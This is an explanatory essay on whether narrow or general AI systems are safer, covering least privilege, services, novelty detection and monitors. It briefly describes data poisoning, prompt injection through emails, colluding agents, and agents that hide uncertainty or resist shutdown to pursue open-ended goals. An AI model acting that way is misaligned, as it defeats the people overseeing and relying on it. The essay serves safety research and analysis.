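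Designers of general systems also face what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can design, but software has no such physical limit, so developers can keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they tend to add another layer of software instead of rethinking the design, until they can no longer understand the system. Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when nobody knows what the software should and shouldn't do. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case, because their developers can't explain how they work internally and build them far from the hospitals and police stations that will use them, without knowing the work done there.

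Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that for many safety-critical jobs the logical choice is a simpler model or no AI at all. The premises support a weaker conclusion. If safety depends on context, nobody can certify a general model for every context at once, but a hospital that uses one at its booking desk can examine what happens when it makes a mistake there. The weather forecasts show that even an unreliable component may be acceptable in the right place. The argument does rule out treating a developer's general safety tests as evidence that the system is safe on a particular ward.

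### Small parts with few permissions

Software engineers usually divide a large program into modules, each with a stated job, so that they can test or replace one without touching the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite SHA-256 as an example, a function that turns any file into a short code that people can use to check whether the file has changed. Because that is all it does, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all modern software depends on it.

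A module with a stated job also needs only a few permissions, and engineers follow the principle of least privilege when they grant it no others. In the hospital with twenty jobs, a program that translates leaflets only needs to receive a leaflet and return text, so it can run without access to the internet, the patient records or a camera. If an attacker takes it over, or a leaflet makes it behave strangely, the worst it can do is produce bad translations. A single general assistant that does all twenty jobs needs all twenty sets of permissions, and an attacker who takes it over gets them all.

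The hospital could instead run twenty copies of one general system and give each copy only the permissions its job requires. Least privilege is therefore a reason to divide up permissions, which is possible with either kind of system. Dividing them is easier with narrow systems, because staff who have a general assistant will keep finding new uses for it and asking for the access those uses require.

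El-Mhamdi and colleagues recognise that a module with limited permissions can still do harm. For example, a language model might only produce text, but if an email program sends its replies without checking them, an attacker can write a message that makes the model pass on spam from one inbox to the next. The module that receives the output has to check it, and engineers can reason about those checks more easily when they know what each module is supposed to send.

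El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that the large models behind general systems are easier to attack. One method is poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples in the training data. Developers defend themselves mainly by discarding contributions that look unusual, and this gets harder as the number of parameters grows. A simplified calculation shows why. Treat each honest contribution to training as a list of $d$ numbers, each of which differs from the correct value by a random amount of about 1. The whole list then lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the correct list, so a filter that judges by distance has to accept anything that close. An attacker who controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the contributions can push all of them that far in one direction, which moves the average by

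$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

An attacker who controls 1% of the contributions moves the average by 0.1 in a model with 100 parameters and by 10 in a model with a million. The basic problem is that honest contributions to a large model are so scattered that malicious ones don't stand out, although better filters can detect that many contributions are skewed in the same direction.

This is mostly an argument against size, since a narrow recommender with trillions of parameters would be just as exposed. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' point about the variety of the data applies more directly to generality. A general model has to learn from huge collections of web pages, some from dubious sources, and a planted page looks like one more odd page among billions. A recipe planted in a collection of chest X-rays would be easy to spot, though an X-ray with a false label would not.

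### When it helps to learn everything together

Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, is a good argument for general-purpose systems, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it very compelling. Someone estimating three or more quantities from imperfect data can reduce the total error by estimating them together, even if the quantities are unrelated.

For example, a hospital wants to know how many minutes late four of its clinics run on average. Each clinic's records give a figure with a random error of typically 2 minutes, so the variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared error) is 4. The obvious method is to accept each clinic's own figure. The alternative is to multiply every figure $x_i$ by the same number, which depends on all $k$ of them:

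$$\hat{x}_i=\left(1-\frac{(k-2)\,\sigma^2}{x_1^2+\dots+x_k^2}\right)x_i .$$

If the records give 4, 4, 2 and 2 minutes, their squares add up to 40 and the multiplier is $1-(2\times 4)/40=0.8$. The new estimates are 3.2, 3.2, 1.6 and 1.6 minutes.

Random errors tend to make a set of figures larger overall than the true values. The multiplier corrects for this, although it seems wrong to lower the eye clinic's figure because of what happened in the skin clinic. With the obvious method, the expected total of the squared errors is $4\times 4=16$. The combined method lowers it to about 14.4 if the true figures are 4, 4, 2 and 2, and to 8 if all four clinics run on time. The combined method's expected total is below 16 whatever the true figures are.

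El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the analogy that a system that learns from all kinds of data should beat a set of systems that each learn from one kind. First, the result behind the analogy doesn't account for the computation required. They note that scientists, who could in principle all study everything, have organised themselves into specialised communities. Second, the result assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Pooling records makes it easier to identify an anonymous patient and lets a malicious contributor influence results for everyone. Recommendation systems learn one person's tastes from other people's behaviour, which has given fake accounts enormous influence over what billions of people see.

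Another limit, more important for unfamiliar situations, is that Stein's result concerns total error, so an individual estimate can get worse. If one clinic runs far later than the other three, the combined method's estimate for that clinic will on average be less accurate than one based on its own records alone. A system that learns everything together may likewise do better overall but worse on the case unlike the rest.

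The paradox is also about the data a system learns from, not the tasks users can give it, so a narrow tool trained on broad data could benefit too.

### Specifying a job, and specialising too far

El-Mhamdi and colleagues think specialisation is most valuable when it comes with a specification, a precise account of what a system does and what it can't do safely. In ordinary software, some programming languages let developers state what a module accepts and returns, then prove before the program runs that the code meets that description. If inspectors could prove that an AI system meets its specification, they would avoid the problem Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised of verifying what a system is trying to do.

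Systems that learn from examples don't fit this method well, and some jobs are hard to specify at all. A full definition of a good translation might take more than a million lines of code, and people disagree about which posts a social network should remove as hateful. Both jobs are narrow, so narrowness doesn't guarantee that anyone can define correct behaviour.

For these cases, El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides, and how. Societies have never agreed on the correct punishment for every crime, but they have laws, and constitutions that govern how to change the laws. Similarly, WeBuildAI, a system for allocating donated food, gives some voting power over its choices to donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity that runs it. A procedure like this could also deal with cases nobody foresaw, if there is time to follow it.

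They also warn against specialising too far. Biologists use the word hypertelia for an organ that has grown beyond its usefulness, like antlers too heavy for the deer, and the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon applied it to machines. A tool that fits one setting too closely may stop working when the setting changes. This is the brittleness that McCarthy described, and testing a system within its job won't fix it. Automation increases the risk because developers can divide work into ever smaller jobs, and a person or a program has to decide where each job ends. If every system is narrow, something else has to handle the situations that none of them covers.

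### Services that can build new services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the proposal Wei Dai was responding to, offers an answer, a collection of AI services that together could do anything people want done, including creating services that don't exist yet.

Drexler's services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service, for example, receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It may contain extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, because good translation requires it, but it uses that knowledge only to translate the text it was given.

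Many AI safety researchers worry about agents with open-ended goals. An agent told to make as much money as possible has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it make more money. A translation service has little reason to do either. If developers train it to translate well with as little computation as possible, trying to acquire more computers would make its results worse. Drexler therefore thinks that a system can be extremely capable without being dangerous in this way if its task is limited.

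Developers would also have more ways to control a collection of services than a single agent. They could limit what information a service receives, how large its model is, and whether it remembers anything between jobs. They could also have several services propose answers and others check them for mistakes.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles covering parts of it. Each service handles the requests that fall on its tile, and requests that fall in a gap go to a broader, slower service that adapts existing services or trains a new one. If that fails, the request goes to a still slower system that does full research and development, which includes working out what the person wants, designing and testing something, putting it into use and improving it as reports come in. A hospital with a cholera outbreak and no program for treating cholera would order one,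 as it might now order a new piece of equipment.

The collection as a whole is a general system by the definition adopted earlier, because users can ask it for anything. Drexler agrees and calls it a form of general AI. The dispute is therefore about whether to put all the abilities and a lasting goal into one agent or to spread the abilities over many parts with small, temporary goals.

Drexler admits there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. People could use the services to build a dangerous agent, and services that work closely together might begin to behave like such an agent. Someone might also instruct a highly adaptable service to make money without limit.

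### Keeping three properties apart

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who help to run the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, don't want to leave the choice of structure to developers. They want to prevent any one system from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to focus on developing what they call tool AI. Aguirre compares the limits he wants governments to set with existing limits on nuclear weapons and human eugenics.

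The proposal would still permit many kinds of AI systems. AlphaFold and self-driving cars each lack at least one of the three properties, and so would a general and very capable adviser that acted only when a person asked. So the proposal is not strictly a case for narrow systems, since narrowness is only one way to stay within the limit.

Limiting a system's generality may be the most durable way to make it safer, because that limit is harder to undo by accident or on impulse than a limit on autonomy. Autonomy is largely a matter of configuration, so anyone with access to a general-purpose system that only gives advice could turn it into an agent in an afternoon. Giving a protein-folding program the ability to negotiate, write code and deceive people would require training something close to a new system.

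Some jobs need autonomy. A self-driving car, for example, can't wait for a person to approve each turn of the wheel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) discusses how to make narrow agents for such jobs. Developers can train an agent only on data about its task, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger one, to transfer only the skills the task requires. They can also restrict the agent's actions, for example to steering and braking for a driving agent, or to moving its own equipment for a laboratory agent. As an extra safeguard, a separate AI with no goals of its own could predict whether a proposed action might cause harm.

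Bengio and colleagues say that people might operate a narrow agent safely if its limited abilities make loss of control unlikely enough, though the risks of agency never disappear entirely. They add that several narrow agents might collude.

### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the services proposal with Drexler over several months, thought it faced a dilemma. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

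Weak services are hard to combine because many jobs don't divide neatly. Ngo's example was writing the comments on Drexler's ideas, which required keeping an overall impression of those ideas in mind and constantly revising it. Planning when a hospital patient can go home is similar. It depends on the test results, the prescriptions, the stairs at home and whether a daughter can visit, and each of these changes what matters about the others. People could split the work among four programs, but they would have to decide in advance what information each program passes to the others. Ngo pointed out that systems that learn their own internal divisions already outperformed those with divisions designed by people.

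Different jobs also require the same abilities. If forty services all need to understand English and plan ahead, merging them into one system would be cheaper, and the merged system could learn a forty-first job quickly.

A powerful service might be needed to combine the others. Ngo imagined an overseer that assigns work to all of them. It would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans, and if it developed goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Businesses would also have reasons to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI service recommends or the way another carries it out, the company may dismiss the chief executive and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

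Events since 2019 have supported Ngo's view of competition. The leading AI companies' main products are general models, and one model now does work that would once have taken dozens of separate services. But the dilemma doesn't show that a general agent would be safer. Ngo thought a collection of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, and mainly doubted that the world would stick to services.

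How much this matters depends on who is choosing. A hospital or a police force can buy narrow tools and accept some loss of convenience. A whole industry will find that harder if general systems are cheaper and better. Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI should specialise because it would perform better, not because it would be safer. If they are right about performance, competition will favour specialised systems, and the second half of Ngo's dilemma will be much weaker.

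### Narrow products made from general models

Because general models are cheap, many products that companies now sell as narrow, such as the locked-down translation tool, consist of a general model, some instructions and a simple interface.

Relins and Birks do not count such products as narrow. In their view, a product should be classified by its underlying model, because it inherits the model's learned biases, opaque workings and ability to produce plausible explanations. They apply the same rule when a general model performs only one step. If it extracts names and dates from a statement and a conventional program does the rest, the whole chain should be checked as a general system.

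Drexler takes nearly the opposite view, that broad knowledge is harmless in itself when the task is bounded. Bengio and colleagues would also accept starting from a general model, if developers reduce it to the skills the task requires. People who favour narrow systems therefore disagree about whether a system with broad knowledge can count as narrow.

The police example suggests that how easily a narrow product built on a base model can be tested depends on what it produces. If the program that flags emergency calls runs on a base model, the force can still play it the 10,000 old calls, count the misses and compare the results for callers who spoke English with those for callers who used an interpreter. It can measure accuracy and bias as well as before. If the product writes summaries, packaging it as a narrow tool does very little to make it easier to test, because the quality of prose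 is still hard to judge.

Some problems remain even with a simple flag. The company that supplies the base model may replace it, and the force's test results would then apply only to the old model. The force can repeat the test, but only if someone tells it about the change. A caller might also say something that the underlying model treats as an instruction, which would be very unlikely with a model trained only to sort calls. As with the hospital's twenty systems, products that share a base model may share its faults.

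On the other hand, the base model may recognise a plea for help in slang that isn't in any of the old recordings. If products built on such a model don't count as narrow, the remaining narrow systems are easier to check, but they lack the broad knowledge that the case for general systems relied on. A locked-down product keeps some of that knowledge and has some of the limits of a narrow system.

### The wait for a new service

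Under the services proposal, developers handle a novel situation by building a new service, which takes time. Drexler acknowledges that broader services would be slower to respond and that the first use of a new one would require data and computation. A delay of a few days hardly matters for many purposes, but in an emergency it may matter more than anything else.

In the flood, suppose 40 pleas for help in mixed languages arrive every hour, and a new translation service for them takes two days to build and test. By the time it is ready, 1,920 messages have arrived. Volunteers might translate some, but for the rest the rescuers must either use the old tool, which nobody has tested on messages like these, or go without a translation. A general system could try to translate every message as it arrives, though perhaps badly.

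AI can now write software very quickly, so building a new narrow system may take hours instead of days. Testing it is harder to speed up. Narrow systems are attractive because people have tested them on many relevant cases, but on the first morning of a flood there are hardly any flood messages to test a new service on. If the developers release it anyway, it will lack the testing that makes narrow systems attractive.

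The system also has to detect when it needs a new service. Drexler suggests describing every task and service by a long list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together, and sending each task to the nearest service. But some service is always nearest, even if it is far away. Lenat and Feigenbaum's spotted car would still go to the skin-disease program if nobody had built a service for cars. The part of the system that assigns tasks has to detect when the nearest service isn't near enough, even though the task is new to every service.

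## The case that recognising the unfamiliar matters more than breadth

If a system could reliably detect that a task was unlike anything its makers had prepared it for, its breadth would matter much less. The skin-disease program would only need to detect that the spotted car was nothing like a patient and return no diagnosis. It could do this without any information about cars. Some researchers therefore argue that a system, whether general or narrow, is safe in a new situation if it detects that the situation is new and then acts cautiously.

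### Machines that know their own limits

In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, the Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy argued that the pressing danger comes from machines that are too dumb. The best AI systems of the time excelled at one task but were useless for anything else. People who see a program beat every human at Go tend to assume it is clever in other ways too, so they trust such systems outside their field. Bundy proposes giving each system "an internal model of their scope and limitations", so that it could warn users when it needs a person's help or shouldn't be used for the task at all. MYCIN had a crude version of this, since it rejected bacteria it had no entry for, but that check missed the cholera case.

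Bundy expected automation to arrive as a coalition of narrow systems, with people directing them, noticing when one faced a situation it couldn't handle, and dealing with the edge cases. Missile early-warning systems show why people are needed. A moonrise and a flock of geese have both set off false alarms, and people prevented retaliation. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American plan to shoot down missiles from space, because the system would have had to act within seconds, too quickly for a person to check its decision.

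Bundy doubted that general systems would come soon, but they have. The argument still applies, since people overrate chatbots too. But modelling its own scope would be harder for a general system, because nobody has a list of what a chatbot can and can't do, whereas the makers of a Go program can describe its scope in a sentence.

### Detect the shift, then act cautiously

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, develops a similar idea into a research agenda in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Plaut argues that many safety failures are cases of misgeneralisation, including the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Trying to train an agent on every possible situation wouldn't prevent them, because it may meet situations that did not exist when it was trained.

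Training data can also leave open what the right behaviour is. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop. In someone's kitchen, a vase stands in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three. A robot built on a general model would probably guess correctly that the owner wants the vase intact, because the model was trained on many descriptions of broken vases. That would settle many such cases. But from broad knowledge the robot can learn only what owners usually want. If this owner has left out a cracked vase to throw away and a plain one that belonged to a grandmother, the robot has to ask what the owner wants done with each.

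People can't watch every action of every system, and they may react too slowly anyway. Plaut therefore wants systems to ask for supervision when they are unsure or in unfamiliar conditions, and to do something harmless until help arrives. One person could then supervise many systems.

Plaut and colleagues tested whether AI agents act more safely when instructed that they can or should quit risky tasks. They ran 12 language models as agents, each on 144 tasks with simulated software tools, and another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. When agents were told to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or didn't know enough to judge them, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling agents just that they were allowed to quit raised safety by 0.17. The researchers did not try an instruction that mentioned safety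 but not quitting, so part of the gain may come from reminding the models to be careful.

An agent with bad goals would presumably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts this, and offers the approach as a way to train agents, not to catch dishonest ones. The approach also doesn't cover harm that arises when several agents interact, even though each behaves safely by itself.

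### What a mentor makes possible

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying everything, which assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. That assumption doesn't hold for a surgical robot. Plaut gives the example of a choice between two actions, one with a permanently good outcome and the other with a permanently bad one. If nothing distinguishes them beforehand, even a brilliant agent can only guess, so it needs help from someone who already knows which action is good.

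Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. In general, an agent that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is regular enough for an agent to learn in a world without catastrophes, an agent can also learn it in a dangerous world, and over time both its extra risk and its rate of asking approach zero.

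Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also do a job well. Regret here compares the agent's total score over $T$ steps with the mentor's, not with the best possible one:

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{mentor}}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{agent}}\Big].$$

They prove that some agent makes both $R_T/T$ and $Q_T/T$ approach zero as $T$ grows, where $Q_T$ is the expected number of requests for help. The agent therefore performs almost as well as its mentor and gradually stops needing one, even though some mistakes are irreparable and it can never start over. Most of the time it follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks for help when the current situation is too far from everything it has seen.

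The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations, but less reliably the more they differ. It also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly and that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. Even then, learning may be extremely slow. The upper bound on regret over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, so the bound on average regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and $2^{22}$, or about four million, times as many with ten. This is a worst case, and a real agent might learn much faster, but describing a street or a hospital ward takes far more than ten dimensions.

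Plaut and Sarah Liaw have also proved that an agent's average regret can still approach zero without a mentor if rewards change gradually as conditions become stranger. On each occasion, the agent can either act or abstain. It begins by acting only in familiar conditions and cautiously works outwards. But the model gives abstaining a score of exactly zero, so the agent always has a harmless option. A car in moving traffic may not have one, unlike a program that can leave a leaflet untranslated.

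### How a system detects that something is new

The simplest method uses the system's own confidence. A model that classifies pictures gives each possible label a probability, and it can flag the picture if the highest probability is too low. Plaut and colleagues tested this idea on multiple-choice questions with 15 language models. The models trained for chat were badly calibrated, so answers they gave a probability of 90%, for instance, weren't right 90% of the time. But answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, especially in more capable models. The probabilities can therefore still help people decide which answers to check.

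Another method measures distance from known cases. The developers store examples of ordinary conditions, and a model turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes have similar lists. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, give a simple version. If $e$ is the embedding of the current scene and $e_1,\dots,e_N$ are those of the stored ones, the strangeness score is

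$$s(e)=-\max_i \frac{e_i\cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}.$$

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The score is therefore low if at least one stored scene resembles the current one, and high if none does. A related method trains a network to reproduce ordinary pictures and flags a picture as new when the error is large. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) includes a driving monitor of this kind, trained on 630 ordinary scenes.

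Developers can also train several copies of a system and look for inputs on which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies with equal test scores can behave differently on unusual inputs. If half the copies at the fruit plant had learned the colour rule and half the shape rule, they would disagree about a green apple. But the method fails if the training data lead every copy to make the same mistake. For example, every copy of the skin-lesion system might have learned to look for surgical ink, and then they would all agree.

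In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end of training it succeeded about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the wall. Plaut and colleagues then tested several methods for deciding when the agent should hand control to an expert. The two best were checking the agent's confidence and asking for help at random, with a small fixed probability at every moment, so that an agent that had wandered for a long time was likely to get help. Disagreement between copies of the agent, and a method based on distance from the training data, did no better than picking levels at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the ones these methods usually face.

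No method did more than moderately well. Asking at random also worked only because running to the wall did no harm, since an agent that broke things on the way would have done so before it asked.

A language model can judge a scene by considering what the things in it mean. A driving system has seen both lorries and traffic lights before, but when a lorry is carrying traffic lights, a language model can recognise that those lights don't control the traffic.

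### Choosing a threshold

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Sinha and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of scores on ordinary scenes, so about 5% of those scenes trigger false alarms. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more hazards.

Suppose a delivery drone meets 10,000 ordinary scenes in a month and 20 that are new and dangerous. The figures below are invented.

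| Ordinary scenes below the threshold | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 95% | 500 | 3 |
| 99% | 100 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 15 |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% catches five more hazards but adds 400 false alarms, or 80 for each extra hazard. Lowering it again to 90% adds 250 false alarms for each extra hazard. If a missed hazard does as much harm as 100 false alarms, 95% is the best of the four thresholds. But only 17 of the 517 alarms at that threshold are real, about one in thirty, and a person who checks them all may soon stop looking carefully.

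The company could fill in the middle column before the drone flew, because it has plenty of ordinary scenes, but it couldn't fill in the last one without examples of situations nobody has foreseen. It could test the drone on made-up hazards, but the real ones may be harder to spot.

Even the false-alarm rate holds only while ordinary scenes stay the same. Sinha and colleagues tested a picture-based detector in a driving simulator. It gave false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes when its stored examples included the same routes. When they removed those routes, the rate rose to 57%, because the detector flagged harmless differences in how streets looked. At that rate, the drone company would get 5,700 false alarms instead of 500.

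### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a robot was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter held a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and the robot discards those below a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks for help. KnowNo sets the threshold using a method called conformal prediction, so as to guarantee a success rate.

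The method sets the threshold using past cases, 400 in these experiments, for which people have marked the correct action. For a target of 85%, it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct action in each case and sets the threshold at the value that about 85% of these probabilities reach. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both options and asks which to use. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking. The options kept will include the correct action in at least 85% of new cases, apart from a small allowance for an unlucky set of past cases. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model makes the robot keep more options and ask more often.

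A robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly stated preferences made correct plans in 41% of trials without help. With KnowNo, which let it ask for help, and a target success rate of 75%, it planned correctly in 76% of trials. But it asked for help at 58% of its steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. Other methods needed even more help to match that success rate.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduced the number of questions by training the model to rule out wrong options more firmly. In a simulated world of keys, balls and boxes, questions fell from 12.7% of steps to 9.7%. With traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars on a different grid, questions fell from 11.7% to 6%, and 98% of the plans were correct.

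The guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the past ones, so it doesn't apply in unforeseen situations. That makes the last result encouraging, but swapping the objects was a mild shift, since the four types of task stayed the same. KnowNo is very good at dealing with ambiguity, such as when a robot is unsure which of two ordinary bowls to use, but in a novel situation a robot can be sure about something it has completely misunderstood.

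### A general model watching a narrow controller

A detector can flag a scene as unusual without determining whether that matters, so Sinha and colleagues split the work between two models. A small, fast model compares each scene with stored ones many times a second. If it flags a scene, a large language model assesses whether the scene is dangerous and selects either carrying on or one of a few prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field. In one trial with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned.

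The large language model needs time to answer, so the controller keeps the drone within reach of every available fallback until the answer arrives. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the model chose. With a controller that ignored the waiting time, it did so in 23% of scenarios, and with one that started planning only after the danger was clear, in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but the researchers measured GPT-4 taking about 19 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning.

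*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system that does its slow reasoning before an emergency. During normal flight, the system queries large models about what could go wrong nearby and where the drone could land, which takes several seconds per question, and stores the answers. In an emergency, it checks places against the stored dangers in about a hundredth of a second and plans a route in 1.3 seconds. With the best embedding model for each setting, it averaged 90% to 97% accuracy over safe and unsafe scenes. People still had to write the general types of fallback, such as "empty flat roofs".

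Ships have the same problem on a longer timescale. Draft rules from the International Maritime Organization would require an autonomous ship that leaves its intended conditions to enter a planned fallback and call its operator. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite research in which people needed more than 20 seconds to take control, and in which operators did worse with three vessels than with one. They therefore built a system to act until the operator takes over. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set already checked to keep the ship on the water, or holds the ship still. Unlike a conventional collision-avoidance system, it can infer from a diver's flag that people are underwater. The operator can override it at any time.

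For cars, the results from 2026 are mixed. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) compressed a vision-language model so that it could check a scene in half a second, about 50 times faster than before, but one compression method left it catching only 10.6% of the hazards. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) had a model predict what a car should do, then compared that with what the car did. Over 235 computer-generated clips, this method missed 25 errors and raised 15 false alarms, compared with 51 and 9 when a model was simply shown the video. In a closely related version, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard.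 A typical answer took 47 seconds.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that tracks the robot's behaviour more than the scene. It checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent with each other, and a vision-language model checks whether the task is making progress. This could catch a robot that is failing even in an ordinary room.

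These designs weaken the claim that recognition matters more than breadth, because the part that recognises what matters is a model with very broad knowledge. Their success is partly evidence for McCarthy's view that a system needs common sense. Such a monitor can still be a narrow system, though, as a MYCIN with common sense could be. The ship's model may have been trained on text about everything from diving to fire, but it can only pick a manoeuvre from a short list.

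### A fallback for the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise told the US road safety regulator in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and so pulled out of the traffic instead of staying still. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that a camera on the car's side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person.

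The car detected that something was wrong and pulled over, a cautious response its designers had prepared. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash, but the designers had not planned for a person trapped under the car. To choose a fallback, a system has to identify the new situation at least roughly, which is what it does worst. A general monitor might have recognised what had happened, but one that took 47 seconds would have responded long after the car had moved.

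Cruise changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. That is a good rule after hitting a pedestrian, but it would be dangerous on a railway crossing.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled at some of the dark junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo paused its service that evening.

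According to Waymo's account, published a few days later, its designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. The cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car would sometimes send Waymo's staff a request to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

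Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day 10 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Plaut's idea that one person can look after many systems works only if the systems don't all need help at the same time, but unfamiliar events such as power cuts, floods and earthquakes tend to affect a whole city at once.

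The stops also do more harm when several happen together. Other drivers can steer round one stationary car, but several at one junction can block buses and ambulances. A company that tests its cars one at a time could find that stopping is nearly harmless, yet still bring a district's traffic to a standstill when many of them stop at once.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cars will then make more decisions without requesting human help, which should be useful in the next power cut. An earthquake that also brought down the mobile network would be harder to handle, because the cars couldn't request help and each would have to find somewhere to stop without blocking the road.

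## Where the positions part, with a worked comparison

A driverless car in an earthquake does harm only if several things go wrong in turn. It has to meet conditions nobody prepared it for, fail to stop safely, and then do the wrong thing. How bad the result is depends on what the car can damage. A translation tool or a hospital assistant does harm in the same way, so one formula can compare narrow and general systems:

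$$H = n\,(1-s)\,m\,h .$$

Here $n$ is the number of new situations a system meets in a year, $s$ is the share of them in which it stops safely, $m$ is the share of the rest that it mishandles, and $h$ is the average harm from a mishandled situation. The first three factors multiply to give the expected number of mishandled situations, so $H$ is the expected harm.

### Which position relies on which term

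People who think general systems are safer expect broad knowledge to reduce $m$, the share of unfamiliar cases that a system gets wrong, as it would have for MYCIN and the cholera patient.

The case for narrow systems relies mostly on $h$, because a program with few permissions can't do much damage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that narrow systems probably lack the general knowledge they would need to escape human control. The case also relies on $n$, because a system with one job gets fewer unexpected requests. Bundy and Plaut care most about $s$.

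These claims can all be true. Someone may accept that a general system handles nine out of ten unfamiliar cases and still prefer narrow systems, because its failure in the tenth could be much worse than a narrow system's.

Progress on one term also doesn't guarantee progress on the others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models and gave them separate scores for how well they cope with changed conditions, whether their confidence predicts their failures, and how much harm they do when they break a rule. These scores correspond roughly to $m$, $s$ and $h$. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

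### A hundred jobs

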